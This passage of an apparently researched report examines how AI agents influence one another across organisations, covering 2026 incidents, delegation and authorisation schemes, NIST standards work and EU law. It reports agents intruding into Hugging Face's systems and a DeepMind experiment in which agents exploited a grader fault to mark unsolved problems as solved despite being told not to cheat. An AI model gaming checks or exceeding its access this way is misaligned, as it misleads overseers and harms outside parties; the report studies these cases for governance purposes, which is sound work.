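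According to the researchers, the activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out about it, probably because the company intervened. OpenAI has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident". Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, though most of the finds are small and many are unconfirmed. Fortune (2026) later reported that researchers think these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face, and that some were active before and after the period first described. The wider activity may therefore have continued after the fall on DSEWiki.

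### When some agents refuse

Copies of the same model do not always join the networks that other copies form. In a Google DeepMind experiment that Clark describes, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. They had a public board, private messages and a shared library that showed every accepted solution, and they were told not to cheat. After 57 minutes they had solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found a fault in the automatic grader, and over the next 27 minutes agents used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

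Only 14 agents took part in the cheating. Nine used the fault readily, and five refused at first and then gave in. Another 24 refused and protested, and 62 never noticed because it was over so quickly. Each solved problem left the pool, so honest agents lost the chance to work on it. This pressured them to cheat, and some of the five who gave in cited it as their reason.

A quarter of the members objected, but the spread did not slow. The protests failed because the agents could not remove a false proof or punish whoever posted it, and the organisers were not watching the channel for complaints. The researchers designed the channels in this experiment, but the result suggests that near-universal participation, as in the Hugging Face attack, is not inevitable when agents share a board.

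### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where only agents were supposed to post. It was designed to put agents in contact with each other, and an owner could tell an agent to sign up. The site's own count after 48 hours, quoted in Brown (2026), was 2,129 agents and more than 10,000 posts. Within three days of opening, more than 150,000 agents had registered, and they were soon writing nearly 43,000 posts a day in over 2,200 communities.

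The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. That is still far more separate owners than in either OpenAI case. But people could also write posts themselves or tell an agent what to post, and Brown describes one much-quoted post about a private language for agents as only "purportedly" written by an agent.

The timing of posts gives a rough indication of whether an agent acted by itself or was prompted by its owner. Many of the agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, and a direct prompt from the owner breaks that rhythm. Of six stories from the site that went viral, none came from an account that clearly ran by itself. Three came from accounts with irregular timing, one from an account with a mixed pattern, and two from accounts with too few posts to judge. Four accounts, posting about 12 seconds apart,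 wrote 32 per cent of all comments.

The trace of human prompting in a conversation halved every 0.65 replies, leaving about 34 per cent after one reply, 12 per cent after two and 4 per cent after three. Later replies were therefore more the agents' own work, but the fast decay is also a sign that a suggestion rarely lasted through several exchanges.

The computer scientists Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou looked directly for influence among the site's agents and found very little. The average content of the site soon stabilised, but individual agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to the agents they dealt with, and no agent had a lasting influence over the others. Frequent interaction is therefore not enough by itself to produce a network in which agents accept one another's suggestions.

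These studies measured only text, so they would not have detected an agent that read a tip on the site and changed its owner's settings without posting about it. Still, the null result fits the site's incentives, because agents on Moltbook had no shared task and gained little by adopting what another agent wrote.

Moltbook also depended on people to keep running. The site closed for 44 hours after a security problem and reset the agents' logins. About 88 per cent of the accounts that returned early showed signs of human direction, partly because an agent could not easily log in again without its owner's help. Meta bought the site weeks later, in March 2026, and no shutdown like that of OpenAI's agents ended it.

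### Comparing the cases with the definition

In a full emergent network, members with separate owners regularly act on one another's suggestions, feedback keeps the activity going, and there is no central controller. The two Amazon sellers' pricing programs are a useful comparison because they were far simpler than any of these agents.

| Case | Separate owners | Mutual acceptance | Self-reinforcement | Who could stop every member |
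|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | No | Yes | Partial, with new agents supplied by OpenAI | OpenAI |
| German wiki | Apparently not | Very likely | Unclear | Apparently OpenAI |
| Moltbook | Yes | Little found | Little sign | Nobody, though its operator could close the site |
| Amazon sellers, 2011 | Yes, two | Yes | Yes | Nobody |

None of the three cases from 2026 combines separate owners, mutual acceptance and self-reinforcement. The Amazon sellers' programs combined all three, but they formed a network of two fixed formulas, which either seller could end alone. The Flash Crash involved many owners and a strong feedback loop, but it lasted minutes, and the exchange could pause trading in the futures for everyone.

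The agents in the Hugging Face case did have a common controller, since OpenAI had given each one its original task and could stop them all. But nobody directed the work they did together. The attack also reached into a company that had accepted nothing from the agents, so it was an intrusion and not a link in a network.

Agents with different owners would probably accept less from one another than OpenAI's agents did. The agents on the board were nearly all copies of one model with the same kind of task, and helping another agent usually took them little effort. These conditions are close to the benevolence and common goals that Durfee and Rosenschein named as assumptions of early multi-agent research. The retailer and the haulier have neither, but trade gives them a reason to act on some of each other's suggestions, which Moltbook's agents lacked.

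The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no such network exists. Investigators were able to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because one company held nearly all the transcripts, and outsiders could study the wiki and Moltbook because both were public. The record of a network that ran between firms would be split across their private logs, and no one would have reason to combine them unless something went visibly wrong.

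## How permission works when a suggestion crosses an organisational boundary

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no permission to enter its systems. Firms that deliberately link their systems do give permission, and they can check it for every request that passes between them. Even if every check works properly, a request can have effects the first firm never agreed to, because each check covers only one step.

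### Six checks on one request

Suppose the ordering system accepts the haulier's discount and asks the route planner to collect 120 cases from the manufacturer's warehouse on Monday at £2.60 a case. The firms need to settle six things before a lorry leaves.

| Check | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who sent the request? | The ordering system, which signed it with a key that only it holds |
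| Representation | For whom does the sender act? | The retailer, whose credential names the system as its agent for buying water |
| Scope | What may the sender ask? | Collection of up to 200 cases a week from this warehouse |
| Receiver's authority | What may the receiver do? | Book one lorry and charge as little as £2.50 a case |
| Revocation | How does the permission end? | It expires, or the retailer withdraws it |
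| Logging | What evidence remains? | Each firm keeps the request, the credential and its own decision |

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent can prove its identity with a valid credential and still lack the authority for a particular request.

Many agents fail even the identity check. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post from the US standards institute NIST, warns that people often share their own passwords with agents, or give them a fixed key that works for whoever holds it. The log may then record an agent's order as the buyer's.

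According to the Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse from buying on its site. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself as an agent and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta answered that the details go into secure storage that the model never reads. Amazon's terms ask agents to identify themselves with a line of text in each request, which any program could copy. Customers may well have been happy for Muse to shop for them, but that did not give Muse Amazon's permission.

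Every organisation whose resources a request touches has to give its own permission. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) give the example that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to anyone. Likewise, the haulier can accept the collection job, but only the manufacturer can give its lorry the slot it needs at the loading bay.

The receiving system can also be tricked into using its own permissions for a sender that lacks them, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. The retailer isn't allowed to see what other customers are sending on Monday's lorry, but the route planner is. If the retailer's ordering system requests the full load list, a planner that checks only its own permissions will send it. To prevent this, the planner must also check what the retailer is allowed to see.

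A withdrawn credential keeps working until it expires if the planner checks the signature without asking the retailer whether the credential is still valid. A credential that lasts 24 hours would work for another 12 hours on average after being withdrawn. Shortening its life to five minutes would cut that to two and a half minutes, but the retailer would have to issue 288 credentials a day.

### Authority that only shrinks

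A delegation chain is the series of steps by which a person or organisation grants authority to a system, and that system grants authority to others. Suppose the retailer's buyer may order up to 1,000 cases a week from any supplier. The buyer lets the ordering system order 200 cases of water a week from the manufacturer. The ordering system authorises the haulier's planner to collect 120 of them on Monday, and the planner authorises a van firm's system to collect 60 of those.

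Each grant fits inside the one before it. If *A*₀ is the buyer's authority and *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are the later grants, the rule is

*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂ ⊇ *A*₃

where ⊇ means "includes everything in". Researchers call this narrowing attenuation. If every system obeys it, no system in the chain can use the buyer's authority for something that the buyer could not do.

Cryptography can enforce the rule. Zhou and Zhang describe a scheme that uses macaroons, a kind of token that any holder can restrict further. The issuer computes a tag from a secret key. Before passing the token on, a holder adds a restriction, such as "60 cases at most", and runs the old tag and the restriction through a one-way function to get a new tag. The next holder receives the new tag and the list of restrictions, but not the old tag. Removing a restriction would mean running the function backwards, which nobody can do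 in practice. The issuer can repeat the calculation from its secret key to check that the tag and the list match.

This stops a grant from growing, but it doesn't determine the grant's initial scope. In some schemes a language model chooses that scope to match the task, so the guarantee depends on a judgement that may be wrong.

Most agent software relies on OAuth, the standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that OAuth is poorly suited to chains of agents that delegate tasks to one another. An OAuth server fixes a token's contents when it issues the token, but agents come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. If a coding agent passes part of a developer's task to a ticketing agent, several nested tokens have to carry the developer's authority.

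Ibrahim and Li propose treating each delegation as a contract whose terms the system checks on every request. A term could limit a grant to ten seconds, or let an agent edit proposals but not budgets. Their method adds these terms to an organisation's existing access rules without rewriting those rules. They support it with formal proofs and speed tests on synthetic data, but neither shows how it would work between firms that keep separate rules.

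### Valid steps with an unintended result

Several grants can together exceed the permission they came from, even if each one is smaller. Suppose the haulier's planner may collect 120 cases but doesn't know which van firm will be free on Monday, so it gives three of them the right to collect up to 60 each. Together the van firms could collect 180 cases. To prevent this, their systems would have to use a shared count of the cases collected.

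Zhou and Zhang describe a system, Bounded Agents, that keeps such a history and budget and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that a single process admits actions one at a time, which is easier to arrange within one firm than among three van firms. Surapani and colleagues say the main remaining gaps are enforcement at the moment an agent acts and limits on aggregation.

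A more basic problem is that most suggestions don't delegate any authority. Suppose the retailer needs only 60 cases one week, so its system cuts the Monday delivery, as it is permitted to do. This leaves 60 spaces on the lorry, which the haulier's planner offers to the bakery's ordering system at a low price. The bakery accepts, bakes more and orders more flour, all within its own limits. The flour mill's scheduler then adds a shift.

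The retailer's buyer had authorised the ordering system to change the size of the retailer's own deliveries. One such change affected working hours at a mill the buyer may never have heard of. No system exceeded its authority, and the shrinking rule never applied, because the planner used the haulier's authority, the bakery's system used the bakery's and the scheduler used the mill's. Each acceptance starts a new chain with whatever authority the accepting firm gave its own system, so influence can pass from chain to chain without narrowing.

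Surapani and colleagues represent authority and information in separate graphs. The delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, and in a well-formed system that authority only narrows as it is passed on. The provenance graph records where information came from and where it can flow. In the example, the retailer's link to the mill exists only in the provenance graph. Ibrahim and Li's method requires the graph of permissions to contain no loops. The original three firms' permissions could meet this requirement even though their suggestions run in a ring.

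A reader commenting on NIST's post similarly writes that when a single agent switches tools or delegates work, every identity can be known and every authorisation valid while nobody can tell whether the work still follows the original intent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) traces part of this problem to a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a worker or agent carries out without questioning them. In a long chain, each agent in this zone becomes an "unthinking router" that passes on small misunderstandings. The paper recommends that agents question requests that are permitted but ambiguous in context. That probably wouldn't have helped in the retailer's case, because a bakery buying cheap lorry space is unremarkable.

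### Three approvals and 39 organisations

Cross-organisational reach is the set of other organisations whose decisions a system can affect, directly or through intermediaries. Suppose every organisation approves three partners to receive and act on its suggestions, and no two lists overlap. The first organisation reaches its three partners in one step, their nine partners in two steps and 27 more organisations in three:

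3 + 9 + 27 = 39

Thirteen organisations (the first, its three partners and those partners' own nine partners in total) each approved three links, so all 39 links had approval. The first organisation approved three of them, or about 8 per cent, and none of the thirteen approved the network as a whole.

Reach grows quickly as the lists get longer. If every organisation approves four partners instead of three, the total more than doubles, to 4 + 16 + 64 = 84.

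These totals are upper limits. Real lists overlap, so in a town with only twelve linked firms, a firm can reach at most eleven others there. Receivers also decline some suggestions. If they accept 20 per cent, the branching number is 0.6 and a suggestion affects about 1.2 organisations on average within three steps. If they accept 50 per cent, the branching number is 1.5 and it affects about 7.1 on average. Reach therefore matters most where receivers accept readily, and the first organisation does not control their acceptance rules.

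Asking a person to approve every step would not solve this. If one suggestion travelled the whole tree, the first organisation's staff would get 39 approval requests, most of them about strangers. NIST warns that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

### What is still missing between organisations

A planner that receives a signed credential has to know whose signatures to trust. Zhou and Zhang list an agreed root of identity among the assumptions behind identity schemes for agents. But Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, point out that agents in an open network may not share an identity provider, an authorisation policy or an audit mechanism. People can log in to a partner firm's software with their employer's account because standards exist for this, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's article,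 no equivalent has been adopted for agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains one of the login standards, told NIST that the identity infrastructure agents rely on is "still maturing in its use and deployment".

Internet routing can rely on five regional registries, but agents have no agreed equivalent. If twenty firms each had to judge the credentials of the other nineteen, they would make 380 decisions. A mistake about an issuer is also serious, because one bad key undermines every credential signed with it. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens for US government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

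Two firms can also verify and follow the same permission but understand it differently. A retailer might allow its ordering system to "adjust deliveries", meaning the time of day, while the haulier's planner takes this to include the address. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* describes a trial by Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone in which language models read contracts and turn their terms into rules for network access. The firms first test each rule without putting it into effect, require human approval for risky changes, introduce rules gradually and feed the system conflicting data to find its weaknesses. A Vodafone manager says work that takes an engineer several weeks can be finished in a day, though this is a participant's claim. Deriving rules from a contract could give both parties a common reference, but only for that contract.

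When something goes wrong, the firms need evidence of who agreed to what. Each firm logs only its own side, so the haulier can show a valid request for 120 cases, but the calculation behind it is in the retailer's records. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that speakers at a 2026 conference noted that the law of delegation developed around human representatives such as estate agents. For now, according to the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson, people's legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents comes from credit card rules. Those rules would be little help to the manufacturer in a dispute over 20 unsold cases. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated and open to challenge afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions.

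Better evidence exposes more of each firm's business. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a design in which every grant in a chain carries a signed record of who authorised whom, when and for what. Any receiving system can check the complete history without contacting a registry. In the water example, the van firm would learn the retailer's name and order size, and could approach the retailer directly next time. If the haulier hid that part of the chain, the van firm would have to take the haulier's word that the retailer had authorised the job. The firms would still have to decide how much to reveal.

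Revocation is harder across firms than within one. Checking signatures offline confirms that the retailer once granted permission, but not that the permission is still valid. Work may also have started before the permission is revoked. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can carry on after its parent's plan changes, and that a stored result can outlast the right to read the source. According to Help Net Security's summary of NIST's guidelines, a cloud provider and its customer have to coordinate tasks that include revoking access and sharing security signals. Those two parties have a contract, which a chain of four firms may not have.

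### NIST's concept paper and what followed

The most prominent public effort on these questions began in February 2026, when Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments on a possible NIST project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The concept paper proposes applying existing standards, including OAuth and the Model Context Protocol, to AI agents. It covers ways to identify agents, grant them permissions, tie them to the people they act for, log their actions and track the data behind their decisions.

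Much of the paper consists of questions about how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf, and how to give an agent only the rights it needs when nobody can predict what it will do. Other questions are how to issue and revoke an agent's keys, and how to keep tamper-proof logs that lead back to a person's approval.

The three use cases are office work, security analysis and software development, all inside one enterprise, where an organisation can control both its agents and the systems they use. The paper leaves external agents from untrusted sources out of the first effort and says later work could address public-facing agents. This is a reasonable place to start, but it postpones the retailer and haulier's problem. To the haulier, the retailer's ordering system is an external agent that it cannot control.

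The first follow-up was the August blog post, which mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry the context of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents and help to narrow it at each step. On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. They cover token lifetimes, revocation and logging, and apply to software of all kinds.

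*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October. It sets out ten tenets, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes are high. An agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

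The project now covers consumers' agents as well as those inside enterprises. According to Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, it drew more than 600 responses, and most of the community prefers adapting existing standards to inventing new ones. He also said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts this kind of work. In November, NCCoE was still inviting comments on a rolling basis on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples. The tenets, as summarised, describe what one agent may do and who answers for it, but none limits the combined reach of agents that each comply.

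### Remedies for a link and for a network

Scoped credentials are the most developed remedy. One scheme in Zhou and Zhang's survey ties each grant to a specific request. In another, a custodian holds the password and carries out only the operation the user approved. Both limit what an intruder or a confused agent can do with a stolen or borrowed permission. But scoped credentials cover only one link, or one delegation chain if every member uses compatible credentials. They would not have stopped the mill from adding a shift, because the mill's scheduler didn't need a credential from the retailer.

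A delegation graph with revocation handles more cases. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, which records every grant as a connection in a graph and defines what happens when someone withdraws one. A system that several parties have authorised keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authorisation remains. If the haulier and the manufacturer have both authorised the van firm to read the loading-bay timetable, the van firm keeps its access when the haulier withdraws. That is sensible, since the manufacturer still wants the van firm to have access, but the haulier may be surprised that the van firm can still read the timetable.

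Such a graph can govern a whole network of grants if every firm reports its grants to the same graph or to graphs that stay synchronised. Zhou and Zhang list coordinated state and agreed revocation rules among the conditions these methods need. Even then, the graph records only permissions, so the retailer's influence on the mill would not appear in it.

Shared records could capture that influence. Zhu and colleagues survey the use of blockchains, ledgers that many parties hold in common and nobody can secretly alter, to record identities, grants, commitments and where information came from. If the haulier, the bakery and the mill all recorded which suggestion led to which decision, somebody could trace the extra shift back to the retailer's smaller delivery and measure how far each firm's influence reaches.

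Shared records could therefore cover the whole network, but they would not provide control over it. Zhu and colleagues stress that a blockchain cannot determine whether an agent's reasoning is correct or whether information is true. The ledger would preserve a false forecast just as it would an accurate one. The firms would also have to disclose, at least to one another, dealings they now keep private.

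Continuous re-authorisation addresses permissions that were right when granted but have since become wrong. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system in which the owner sets a ceiling on an agent's authority. Below that ceiling, the agent's authority depends on evidence that it can be trusted in present conditions. That evidence has to be both valid and applicable. A test of a trading agent in calm markets may remain valid in a crash, but it no longer applies, so the system might cut the agent's limits or require human approval.

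Every change in authority raises a version number, which Shajari calls an epoch. In his example, an order receives approval under epoch 41 and waits in a queue. Before it is sent, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, which raises the epoch to 42. The checkpoint in front of the market rejects the order because its approval is out of date. Shajari tested the method only on scenarios with a simulated broker, and he does not claim that it prevents harmful behaviour in other fields.

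Between firms, this remedy governs one link, and only if the haulier's planner checks the retailer's current epoch before acting. The retailer could still use it to respond to trouble in the network by cutting its ordering system's limit from 25 to 5 per cent whenever orders rise three weeks in a row while sales stay flat. This would damp the loop among the three firms without anyone having to measure the loop gain. But the retailer would be reacting only to effects on itself, because its sales and orders don't show effects on the mill.

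A suggestion could also carry a count of the steps it has travelled, and systems could agree to ignore any suggestion past its second step. If each organisation has three partners, that would cut the maximum reach from 39 organisations to 12 (3 + 9). But systems rarely forward a suggestion unchanged. When the haulier's planner offers the bakery spare space, it writes a new offer in the haulier's name. The count would continue only if the planner recorded that the retailer's smaller delivery had freed the space, and the haulier has no obvious reason to want that, since it would make its offers easier to refuse.

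## Who should authorise reach across organisations

In the bakery example, the retailer's smaller delivery led to an extra shift at a flour mill, and nobody had authorised the retailer's system to have that effect. Almost no rule in force at the end of 2026 requires such authorisation. Most existing rules place duties on whoever builds or deploys a single system, but do not specify who should decide how far its influence may extend.

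### What the rules require

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched some of the most detailed guidance on AI agents in January 2026. The framework asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep people accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes it as non-binding.

In May, IMDA revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on comments from more than 60 companies. The framework now has a section on risks from multiple agents, such as agents that work towards conflicting goals, and pricing agents at different firms that settle on high prices without being told to collude. In the water trade, for example, a supply chain agent might invent a stock figure, causing later steps to reorder far too much or too little. IMDA adds that outcomes are harder to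 test and anticipate when agents cross organisational boundaries, especially if a firm can't inspect the other systems.

The remedies, however, apply only to one firm and its direct partners. An organisation that deploys agents stays accountable for what they do. It should settle obligations in contracts with outside parties, ask them for disclosures and logs, and reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. Following all of this advice would not have led the retailer to think about the mill. The framework also focuses on agents built on generative models rather than traditional ordering systems.

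The EU's AI Act is binding, though its duties start in stages. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate category, so the rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models apply to them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and a system's field of use determines whether it is high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) contrasts an agent that screens job applicants, which is high-risk, with one that uses the same technology to summarise meetings, which is not. Ordering bottled water is not on the list of high-risk uses, but the mill's scheduler might be covered if it allocated work to individual employees. The high-risk duties start only in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for regulated products such as machinery.

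Three parts of the EU regime come close to covering interactions between systems. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, examines them. (She works at Microsoft AI and wrote the brief as a fellow at the Mila research institute.)

- Article 72(2) requires the provider of a high-risk system to analyse how it interacts with other AI systems once it is in use. Each provider analyses only what its own system encounters, and the Act has no mechanism for pooling the findings.
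- Draft guidelines from May 2026 treat linked systems as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. As Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains, this prevents providers from escaping the rules by splitting a system into parts. Nugteren objects that it misses agents under separate control whose combined effect serves no single purpose, which is the three firms' situation.
- A voluntary code for the makers of general-purpose models lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies they should test for. But tests of one model cannot detect what happens only between models. Nugteren cites an experiment in which two models wrote vulnerable software in 43 per cent of cases when researchers combined them, against less than 3 per cent when each worked alone.

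*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) traces such gaps to the Act's unstated assumption that a system has clear boundaries when someone deploys it and that responsibility divides neatly between people in defined roles. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) likewise conclude in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. Even the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI does not cover an agent that talks only to another machine, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*. The two pricing formulas that drove up the price of a biology book in 2011 would probably not count as AI under the Act, which is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.

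Data protection law has a better model of authority along a chain of companies. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a client may bring in a subcontractor only with the client's prior written authorisation. If that authorisation is general, the processor must tell the client about any planned change to its subcontractors so that the client can object. The subcontractor takes on the same duties, and the first processor remains liable to the client if the subcontractor fails to meet them. These rules do not cover an order for 120 cases of water, which contains no personal data. They also would not fit the bakery, which buys lorry space for itself, not for the retailer.

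EU competition law prohibits agreements and concerted practices but lets a firm adapt to its rivals' prices on its own, so pricing systems that learn to keep prices high without any contact may well escape it. A shared platform makes a finding of coordination easier. In the Eturas case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system had messaged travel agencies that it would cap their online discounts at 3 per cent. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume that an agency which knew of the message had taken part in the coordination, unless the agency had, for example, publicly distanced itself or told the authorities. An organisation that knows of a shared setting and does not object can therefore become responsible for it.

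### What a broker has to check

Finance has the clearest rule for automated orders that affect strangers. Some US brokers used to let customers' programs send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's name, without checking them first. The SEC proposed ending this practice in January 2010 and adopted its Market Access Rule that November, six months after the Flash Crash.

A broker that provides access must now run automatic checks that stop an order before it reaches the exchange if it would take the customer over a preset credit limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to the customer. Its chief executive must certify them every year. EU law similarly makes a firm that gives clients direct electronic access responsible for ensuring that those clients follow the market's rules.

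Brokers have good reason to take the checks seriously. In August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, because one of its servers was still running old code. It lost more than $460 million, and the SEC later fined it $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

In finance, a broker can see and block its customers' orders, and it can lose money if it fails to block one it should have. But it sees only its own customers, and a limit that is prudent for one firm can make a crash worse when many firms hit their limits at once. So exchanges can also pause trading for everyone, under rules that a regulator approves. Authority over reach is split, with the broker responsible for each customer, the exchange for the shared market and the regulator for the rules.

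### Four questions, five candidates

Anyone who authorises reach between organisations needs to be able to do it well and have a reason to. Candidates can be tested on whether they can see the network, can stop it, bear the consequences of harm, and answer to the people affected. Being able to stop the network should mean more than having an off switch. An opinion article in Social Europe defines control as the capacity to understand what is happening, intervene and change direction.

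The table gives the answers for the retailer, the manufacturer and the haulier, and for the bakery and the flour mill that became involved because the haulier had spare lorry space.

| Who authorises | Sees the network? | Can stop it? | Bears the costs of harm? | Answers to those affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each deployer for its own side | Its own part | Its own system | Its own losses | Its own staff and customers |
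| The linked firms by contract | What members share | If the contract allows it | Members' losses | Members only |
| A platform operator | Traffic on the platform | On the platform | Rarely, unless the law requires it | Mainly its paying users |
| A regulator or registry | What it can demand | Yes, but slowly and within its borders | No | Yes, through courts and elected governments |
| Several bodies with divided powers | If they share information | Each in part | Depends on the design | By several routes |

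### Each deployer for its own side

IMDA holds this view, and the ten tenets from the US standards institute NIST support it. The pharmaceutical company MSD applies a strict version of it to its 75,000 employees. According to IMDA's case study, MSD by default confines agents built into outside software to that software's own platform, because vendors may not have fully tested what their agents do across platforms.

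If the retailer decides alone, it has very little information. In the first fortnight of the example, it gained £40 while the haulier lost £48, so its own accounts would show a success. It could cut its ordering system's limit but could not stop the haulier from selling the spare space to somebody else. It also has no dealings with the mill's workers.

The same approach looks much better when applied to the mill, which also deploys a system. Its managers can see the proposed shift and cancel it, they pay the overtime, and they deal with the workers every day. They are in a better position to authorise the shift than the retailer, the haulier or a distant regulator, and they don't need to know why the bakery wants more flour.

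Separate decisions fail when they cause harm only in combination. If ten electricity companies all switch on their customers' car chargers at the same hour, they can overload the grid, even though each company's decision was defensible. If every firm in a network copied MSD, the firms would avoid many such surprises but give up most of the gains from linking.

### The linked firms by contract

IMDA advises firms to agree on obligations with each direct partner, and Nugteren wants templates that would let buyers demand identification, logging and coordination safeguards from suppliers of agents. Neither proposes one contract for a whole network. The closest existing duty is again in data protection law. Companies that jointly decide why and how to use personal data must agree who does what, and people can exercise their rights against any of those companies.

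A joint contract would help because none of the three firms' systems measures the total. If the firms pooled their costs each month, they would find the £8 loss. They would also find that the retailer's gain cannot make up for the haulier's loss, so the discount is a bad deal for the group unless the extra cases save a production run or a trip. They could then agree to offer it only when they would. The contract could also require the retailer to mark cases bought for a discount, which it otherwise has little reason to do.

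But a contract covers only those who sign it, and this one leaves out the bakery, the mill and the mill's workers. Suppose the firms tried to include everyone within three steps of the retailer, up to 39 other organisations if each has three partners. Forty signatories would have to agree to every change unless they gave someone the power to decide for them, and whoever held that power would be close to a central controller. Some signatories would probably be competitors, which can break competition law by pooling data on their orders and prices.

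### The case for nothing beyond ordinary contract

Many business people would say that firms need no approval for their AI systems to reach across organisations. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs are low and rights are clear, the parties to a dispute can agree on an efficient arrangement themselves. The policy writer Adam Thierer has defended a broader view, called "permissionless innovation", that people should be free to try new things by default and the law should deal with harms as they appear.

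The argument is strong in the mill's case. The haulier sold space that would have gone empty, the bakery got a cheap delivery, and the mill sold more flour. Each firm accepted because it expected to gain. When a shopper switches from bread to rice, the change eventually reaches a mill too, and nobody thinks the shopper should have asked permission. Most reach travels through prices and orders. Economists separate such effects, which a working market can usually absorb, from effects that fall on people without their consent, such as pollution.

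Prior approval also costs money. The three firms could save £450 a fortnight by linking their systems around a bigger lorry. If a twelve-week review delayed the link, they would lose £2,700 in savings. The review would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least that much harm on average, for example through a 10 per cent chance of preventing a £27,000 loss. A few links might meet that standard, but a link for bottled water almost certainly wouldn't.

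Drug regulation has prompted the same complaint for decades. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how critics of the stricter US safety and efficacy reviews that followed a 1962 law claimed the reviews caused a "drug lag", in which patients waited too long for useful treatments. People harmed by a delay often never find out, whereas the victims of a bad approval are easy to identify, so an official who wants to avoid blame has a reason to wait.

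Ordinary contracts work less well when systems amplify a change faster than their owners can renegotiate, as happened within minutes in the Flash Crash. They also work less well when the harm falls on people who have no contract with anyone in the network, or when the victims can't prove who caused it. Social Europe's article argues that the law relies on tracing a harm to an action and an actor, which is hard when thousands of interactions contributed.

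The evidence suggests that tracing the cause of a failure is difficult. Nugteren cites a 2025 study of failures in groups of agents, where the best automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the decisive step 14.2 per cent of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to annotate the logs and marked between 15 and 30 per cent of cases as uncertain. They had complete logs, which the victim of a network spread across five firms would not have.

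New EU rules on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, help a little. They cover software and take into account the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to it. But they compensate individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a firm left with unsold water would still depend on its contracts.

Ordinary contracts therefore seem adequate for authorising most links between organisations, but not all. The hard part is identifying the exceptions without reviewing every link.

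### The operator of a shared platform

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in designed markets that are completely or partly separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check actions such as payments before they took effect in the real world.

Market design is the first of four layers of defence. The others are the safety of each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. Tomašev and colleagues expect each layer to fail sometimes and rely on the failures being largely unrelated. If each layer missed one problem in ten, independently of the rest, only one problem in 10,000 would get past all four. If all four used the same model to recognise problems, as many as one in ten might get through. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that responsibility is hard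 to track among many agents and that central oversight may not be possible.

*Institutional AI* takes up their proposal and concentrates on incentives. It describes a "governance graph", a formal map of who can act, what others can observe, which actions are penalised, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. The aim is to make obeying the rules an agent's best option, whatever goals it picked up in training.

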